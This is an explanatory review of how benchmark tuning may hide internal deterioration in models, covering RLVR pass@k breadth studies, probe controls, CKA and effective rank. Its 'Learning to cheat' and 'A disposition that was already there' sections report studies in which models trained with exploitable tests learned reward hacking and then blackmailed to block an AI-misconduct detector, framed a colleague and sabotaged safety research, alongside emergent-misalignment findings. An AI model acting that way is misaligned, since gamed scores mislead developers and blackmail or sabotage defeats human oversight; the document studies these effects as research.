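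Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read some solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found the same reversal in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing explains some of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

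Another reply is that breadth often does fall, but because models are trained for too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on the same mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

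Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so solving it more often cannot increase breadth. But training still favours the solutions the model already tends to produce, which can crowd out rarer ones that other problems need. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Even in ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though more were lost. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for another model, with 6.3% of problems lost and 5.4% gained.

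These gains and losses count against the idea that reinforcement learning can only select from what a model already does. They also show that the net fall in breadth depends on the training rule. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) found that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved. When Zhou changed the training rule to keep the model close to its original behaviour on those problems, both first-try accuracy and breadth were higher than with standard reinforcement learning.

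The effect of training also depends on the problems. Cheng and colleagues most often found higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, mathematics training improved both. First-try accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, adding 5,000 coding exercises to the training data changed whether breadth rose or fell.

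They also sorted the Qwen model's solutions by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. The base model might have used these strategies if given more attempts, so they were not necessarily new.

*AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do, and reinforcement learning clearly widened the range of problems it could solve. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version could not, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. Training started from a supervised fine-tuned model, whereas Yue and colleagues' mathematics comparisons started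 from base models.

Reinforcement learning can thus narrow or widen the range of problems a model solves, and narrowing is common in mathematics when training is long and the base model already does fairly well. These results are all evidence about behaviour. If the probability of a rare solution falls from 1% to 0.001%, the solution will almost never appear in a realistic sample, but the model may still represent everything it needs to produce it. None of these pass@k studies checked whether any trace of the lost solutions remained in the model's internal representations. Bangera and Gupta measured both breadth and internal signals, but their model lost no breadth. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three problems out of 128.

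### Learning to cheat

A model that finds a fault in a checking program can raise its reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a form of Goodhart's law, and by itself it would only make the score misleading. But a model that learns to cheat in one setting may also behave worse in others, which is more worrying. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this effect in models trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Jose and Stastny, who have since replicated the main effect, write in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

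Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems. They changed the expected answers in the tests to wrong ones, so an honest program would fail. They also gave the model hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run or copying the expected answers into the code. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time after only 24 training steps.

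They then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to detect misconduct by AI. In another, it was an assistant at a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also tested it with a wide range of other scenarios. Another AI model judged the responses, and the researchers averaged the results into a misconduct score between 0 and 1.

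Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, and in the five runs the final scores were between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or when the researchers repaired the tests and trained the model on the same problems. The comparison with repaired tests rules out reinforcement learning on programming as the cause.

As a remedy, the researchers added an instruction during training saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable here. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found this method, called inoculation prompting, the most reliable of those they tried. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

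They hoped to get the same protection without changing the instructions during training. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as helping developers find faults. The model then described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. After learning to cheat, however, it behaved worse than the unprotected models, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Its stated view of cheating poorly predicted how later training would affect it.

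Cheating cannot be the whole cause of the harm, because the instruction prevented most of the harm while the model still cheated. What the model learned from cheating seems to depend on whether the context presented cheating as wrongdoing. The scenarios were artificial and the researchers deliberately encouraged the cheating, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does in ordinary development.

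### A disposition that was already there

Jose and Stastny measured behaviour, so their results do not show what changed inside the model. Studies of a related effect, emergent misalignment, give some indication. Researchers first saw this effect when they fine-tuned a model on code with undisclosed security flaws and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

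In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' internal activations before and after such training. They found several patterns they call misaligned personas, of which a toxic persona most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a small set of directions linked to misconduct exists in the model before any harmful training. In its experiments, removing those directions from the hidden values throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

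This looks more like activating an existing disposition than destroying knowledge. The quick recovery with harmless examples also suggests that the original good behaviour was still easily accessible. But most of this evidence comes from models trained on bad examples, and cheating on a test might involve different internal mechanisms.

### When only the score is wrong

Other problems with benchmarks affect what a score means but are not evidence of damaged representations. The most familiar is leaked test questions. If the questions and answers appear in the pretraining text, a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It will score about 60%, but the extra ten points don't reflect any ability to answer new questions. Results on AIME 2025 are stronger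 evidence in the dispute over breadth than results on older competitions, because its questions appeared after the base model's pretraining text had been collected.

Faulty tests can be even more misleading. With Jose and Stastny's altered tests, a model could get a nearly perfect score without writing any correct programs.

When a model cheats on some tasks, its measured ability also depends on how evaluators count those tasks. Suppose it solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, exploits a fault in 30 and fails the other 30. Its score is 70% if the exploits count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if evaluators exclude the exploited tasks. The model's parameters are the same in all three cases, so we cannot use the differences between the scores to tell whether tuning has harmed anything inside it.

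## How can hidden deterioration be detected?

Finding out how tuning has changed a model's internals requires measuring something besides the benchmark score. A network has thousands of hidden values, so researchers who start looking only after tuning will nearly always find some that look worse.

### A procedure

Developers should decide before tuning which unscored properties they care about and how they will measure them. For an image classifier, one property might be whether the last hidden layer distinguishes makes of car. The choice of measure matters. For example, the ranking of density functionals depended on how chemists measured the density error. The choice of layer matters too, because if researchers test 100 layers and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look damaged even if none is.

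The developers then measure each property before tuning and at several checkpoints during it. They also need several copies of the model that differ only in random seed. Suppose a probe's accuracy on five copies is 86, 88, 90, 91 and 95% before tuning. A single tuned model at 88% is two points below the average but well within the range that seeds alone produce. If each of the five copies drops about two points during tuning, chance is a much less likely explanation.

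To find out whether optimising the score caused the fall, the developers should also tune matching copies towards a different target for the same number of steps.

Finally, researchers should alter the changed feature inside the model and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Otherwise they may have found a feature that the model never used.

Researchers who find no change also need to show that their probes could detect one, as Bangera and Gupta did in their reinforcement-learning study.

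### Probes that learn too much

A linear probe can be accurate because the model represents a property clearly, or because the probe has learned the task from its own training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) distinguished between these explanations using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech.

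For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with probes that had a hidden layer of their own. All the figures are percentages or percentage points.

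| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise most of the random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

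Now suppose that tuning lowers a probe's accuracy from 90% to 88% and its accuracy on the control task from 85% to 70%. Selectivity then rises from 5 points to 18. Memorisation could explain most of the original 90% but much less of the later 88%, so the two-point fall is poor evidence of damage to the property.

The higher selectivity doesn't prove an improvement either. It rose because the random labels became harder to learn, probably because the hidden values now identify individual words less clearly. That could be a loss for someone who needs the exact words.

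Hewitt and Liang found a real case like this in ELMo. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe may have been slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, which assigns each word a random label. The label depends on the word's identity, which the representation encodes, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The paper's own probing method looked the least selective on control tasks, although its other tests suggested the opposite.

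Shuffling labels across whole sequences avoids some of this difficulty, since the same word no longer always has the same label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control for networks that track nested brackets. Probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed at about 24% accuracy, no better than a baseline that used only the position in the sequence, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

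### Comparing two layers

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing the layers of neural networks. Let X and Y be tables of the two layers' values, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in M. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs identically, apart from a rotation, a reflection or a change of overall scale, and 0 if the layers have no linear relation.

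CKA measures difference, not damage. Swapping X and Y gives the same number, so the formula cannot show which version is better.

It can also miss serious damage. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons. One separates vehicles from animals, and its values have a standard deviation of 10. The other separates BMWs from Audis, and its values have a standard deviation of 1. Deleting the second neuron removes everything the layer held about the make of car, but CKA between the old and new layers is

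100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found a similar failure in a real language model. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, which are the directions along which its values vary, starting with the directions of least variation. They counted a change in CKA as detectable if it exceeded the difference between networks trained with different seeds. CKA showed no detectable change until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

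Comparing a change with seed-to-seed variation prevents false alarms, but it can hide real damage if the measure is insensitive. Another measure in the study detected the deletions much sooner but was too sensitive to the random seed. By that measure, the same layer in two differently seeded networks looked less alike than different layers within one network.

CKA can raise false alarms too. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving one input's representation far enough from the rest can bring CKA close to zero in a large dataset, even if nothing else changes. They also show that CKA can fall sharply when the representations of two groups of inputs move further apart, even though the same linear classifier separates them by the same margin.

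*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied a network that labelled the parts of a picture and learned new classes in stages. A small change in its activations severely affected what it could do. The researchers detected the problem by stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests the combination. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that the similarity measure CKA could differ greatly from the results of stitching, and notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

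Gröger and colleagues describe a version of CKA that removes the false similarity caused by using too few inputs, but it still does not measure usefulness. Other measures also have weaknesses. Klabunde and colleagues surveyed studies that compared similarity measures with networks' behaviour and found that no measure was consistently best.

### Counting the directions in use

Effective rank estimates how many directions a layer uses to distinguish its inputs. Every table of hidden values has a set of singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how strongly the table extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Effective rank first turns these into shares and then combines the shares:

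pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one singular value makes up 80% of the total and the others make up 10%, 5% and 5%, the effective rank is about 2.0. If one makes up nearly all of the total, the effective rank is close to 1.

Researchers calculate this measure in different ways. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) uses one version based on the singular values and another based on their squares, and prepares the data differently for each. Squaring alone reduces the 2.0 in the example to about 1.1, so comparisons between checkpoints are meaningful only if they use the same version.

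A falling effective rank may mean that a layer has lost detail, but it can also be harmless. For example, early in training, the last layer of a network that reads the time from photographs of clocks might vary with both the time and the colour of the wall. If training then removes the colour information, the effective rank falls, but the network can still read every clock. The loss would matter only if someone later wanted to use that layer to identify the wall's colour.

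*Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) describes a method that lowers effective rank while maintaining predictive performance in networks that make predictions from tables of data. It does this by deliberately making the singular values less even. A high rank does not guarantee quality either, since random noise spreads across many directions.

### Changing a feature to see what it does

Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether it affects behaviour. Weight sweeps, which revealed the entanglement in the skull network, do this by altering the model's parameters. Causal interventions alter its activations while it runs.

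In activation patching, researchers run the model on two similar inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copy a hidden value from the first run into the same place in the second and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Causal tracing is similar, but the second input is a corrupted version of the first, and researchers measure how much the copied value restores the correct output.

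Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.9 on the clean input and 0.1 on the corrupted one. If restoring one hidden value raises it to 0.7, that value has recovered

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 75%

of the loss.

The effect of deleting a feature is hard to interpret. If the model stores the same information in several places, it may behave normally after losing one copy. *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a single direction therefore cannot test whether a feature is necessary. Training a new probe after the deletion can show whether the information is still there. A deletion can also disrupt a model simply by giving it unusual hidden values. Comparing the result with that of deleting a random direction of similar size helps to separate this general disruption from the effect of losing the feature.

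Researchers can test for deterioration by putting hidden values from an earlier checkpoint into a later one. If a lost ability returns, the change in those values probably helped cause the loss. If it does not, the result is ambiguous, because the later layers may also have changed and become unable to use the old values.

### New tasks and known laws

Researchers can check whether a model's features are still useful by freezing them and testing them on unfamiliar tasks, as when ImageNet features were reused to recognise cars. The correct answers to these tasks are known, so researchers can measure any drop in performance directly. But they should choose the tasks before tuning the model, because almost any model will get worse at something.

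Known laws and symmetries provide tests that need no correct answers. Rotating an isolated molecule cannot change its energy, so a model that predicts energies should satisfy

E(rotated molecule) = E(molecule).

A molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation. If a model's predictions for the same molecule in ten orientations differ by 0.001 eV before tuning and 0.02 eV afterwards, tuning has made the model less consistent with physics, even if nobody knows the true energy. Similarly, changing the names of the people in an arithmetic problem should not change a language model's answer.

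These tests can prove that something is wrong, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. For example, a model that predicts zero energy for every molecule passes the rotation test. A test is also valid only if the law it checks applies to the model's quantities, which was uncertain when Skala's developers checked the sign of its kinetic correlation energy.

### Which tests have a right answer?

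Some of these methods compare a model with known facts, while others depend on an opinion about what good internals look like.

| Method | What it provides | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Accuracy on known labels | Whether the model needs this information in a simple form |
| Causal intervention | The measured effect on the output | Whether that effect is desirable |
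| Unfamiliar task | Accuracy on known answers | Which tasks matter |
| Law or symmetry | The size of any violation | Whether the law applies to the model |
| CKA | The difference between two layers | Whether the difference is harmful |
| Effective rank | The spread across directions | How much spread a layer should have |

Judging a network by its tidy hidden patterns or its resemblance to monkey neurons also depends on such an opinion. These measures are more useful if they predict a failure that researchers later confirm.

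### A signal that was mostly in the question

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (October 2026) show how easily a successful probe can mislead. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, they tested whether language models have a distinct internal signature for questions that need reasoning, using five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters from the OLMo, Apertus, Qwen and Gemma families.

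Researchers took 100 questions from each of 16 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Eight subjects, such as anatomy and world history, represented knowledge, and eight, such as formal logic and abstract algebra, represented reasoning. They trained a linear probe on the model's hidden values at the end of each question, before the model began to answer, using some subjects for training and others for testing.

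The probe distinguished the two groups in every model, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1. To see how often such scores would occur by chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for all 12,870 ways of dividing the subjects into two groups of eight. In each model, fewer than 0.5% of the divisions produced a score as high as the real one.

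But formal logic questions use different words and symbols from history questions, so the researchers trained another probe on short strings of characters from the question text alone. They reduced the text and the hidden values to 64 numbers each, and kept the probe type and held-out subjects the same. The text probe scored 0.755, and the probe trained on hidden values scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher. Between 18% and 44% of the possible divisions gave an advantage at least that large. Most of what the original probe detected could therefore have come from the wording.

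The location of the signal was also unstable. For each model, the researchers found the layer and type of hidden value that best separated the two groups. In Gemma, the best layer was 23 for the MMLU questions, 12 for a harder version of the test, and 14 for a mixture of benchmarks. None of the five models had the same best location for all three sets. A different selection rule gave a different location from the original rule in all 15 comparisons.

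They also tried dividing the subjects alphabetically, which should have no meaning to a model. When questions from every subject appeared in both the training and test data, a probe on OLMo scored 0.802. When they held out whole subjects, the score fell to 0.574, which was not significant. The first probe had probably learned to recognise individual subjects rather than a property shared within each group.

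The study does not rule out a real difference between knowledge and reasoning, because one version of its test often missed artificial signals that the researchers added to OLMo's hidden values. That version detected none of the ten signals at moderate strengths and only five of ten at the greatest strength.

They also measured how far apart the two groups were during the pretraining of two models. In OLMo 3, accuracy on the knowledge questions rose from 28% to 59%, while the separation in the layers' outputs fell from 0.275 to 0.156. In Apertus 1.0, accuracy rose from 26% to 62%, but the separation increased from 0.252 to 0.323. Someone who treated weaker separation as a sign of damage would have flagged OLMo but not Apertus, although accuracy rose by a similar amount in both. Each model was trained only once, so it is unknown how much these results would vary with the random seed.

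### Can internal measures predict failures?

The strongest recent evidence that hidden deterioration can be detected comes from Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They treated the features of all pictures in one category as a cloud of points, measured its shape, and tested whether that shape predicted how useful the frozen features would be for new categories.

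Their measures come from a formula for how many neurons a simple classifier needs to separate the clouds:

N = P × D / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)].

More precisely, N is the smallest number of random combinations of neurons for which the clouds remain separable at least half the time. P is the number of categories, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their spread relative to their centres, and Ψ is a measure called utility, which falls when a network compresses the clouds inefficiently. By this formula, a lower dimension makes the familiar categories easier to separate, so training for a benchmark may reduce the dimension. But Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower dimension and utility tended to do worse on new categories.

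This pattern first appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Later tests used ImageNet networks that had two published versions with the same design. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet. In RegNet Y 1.6GF, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.9%, but dimension fell from 11.1 to 8.6. With frozen features, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 40.6% on cars and from 42.8% to 25.9% on aircraft.

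The two geometric measures gave a clear prediction for 14 designs. Across nine new tasks, these predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor, since the newer version performed better in only about a third of these comparisons.

This success is less impressive than it looks, because the measures rated the older version better in 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The measures also did badly for some large Vision Transformers, and for the largest they were right on only one of nine tasks. Nor did they predict performance on corrupted pictures of familiar categories, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

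In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) looked for signs that a model would fail on altered or newly collected pictures. They connected each picture to its nearest neighbours in the same category and measured the complexity of the resulting network. Across checkpoints of small CIFAR-10 classifiers, higher complexity went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar pictures (correlation −0.88). Shuffling the labels or features removed this relation, which suggests that it depended on how the pictures were organised.

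However, the average size of the feature values predicted accuracy slightly better, with a correlation of −0.91. CKA had a correlation of only 0.11. Many quantities change steadily during training, so a measure can correlate strongly with accuracy across checkpoints even if it has little to do with the cause of a failure. A better test would compare models that are equally accurate on familiar pictures, as Chou and colleagues did with their CIFAR-10 networks.

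There is less evidence for language models. Chou and colleagues cite work from 2025 that used attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses the effective rank of a model's weights to predict how much performance the model loses when compressed. But the researchers chose their method of averaging across layers partly because it gave strong correlations, so the predictions might be less accurate for new models.

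None of these measures is reliable enough to replace a direct test of the ability of interest, but they could help developers decide which checkpoints to examine more closely. Chou and colleagues suggest that developers might also build geometric measures into training, but the measures would then become another proxy to optimise. Davari and colleagues demonstrated the risk by raising and lowering CKA without substantially changing a network's behaviour.

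### What an outside evaluator can check

An evaluator who can see only a model's outputs can test it on new questions, unfamiliar tasks and questions altered in ways that should not affect the answer, such as changed names. If the developer still offers the earlier version, the evaluator can also sample many answers to each question from both versions to see whether the newer one solves a narrower range of problems. These tests can reveal lost abilities, but they cannot show whether the model has lost the underlying information or merely stopped using it.

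An evaluator who can read activations can use probes with controls, calculate effective rank and compare layers. Causal interventions also require permission to change the activations. An evaluator with only the finished model can describe its present state, but needs the model from before tuning to tell whether that state is worse.

Checkpoints saved during training show when a property changed and whether the benchmark score was rising at the time. The developers of OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.0 have published many checkpoints, but as of August 2026 only the final version of Apertus 1.5 was available. Examining published models can take little computing power. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad ran all their reported analyses on a single graphics processor, and collecting the hidden values for their main comparison of five models took about 75 minutes.

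Checkpoints from one training run cannot show that optimising the score caused a decline. To show that, an evaluator would have to repeat the training with other seeds and another target, which requires the training code, the data and enough computing power. Most outsiders could not afford this for a large language model, so they would have to ask the developer to do it or use a much smaller model, whose results may not apply to the large one.
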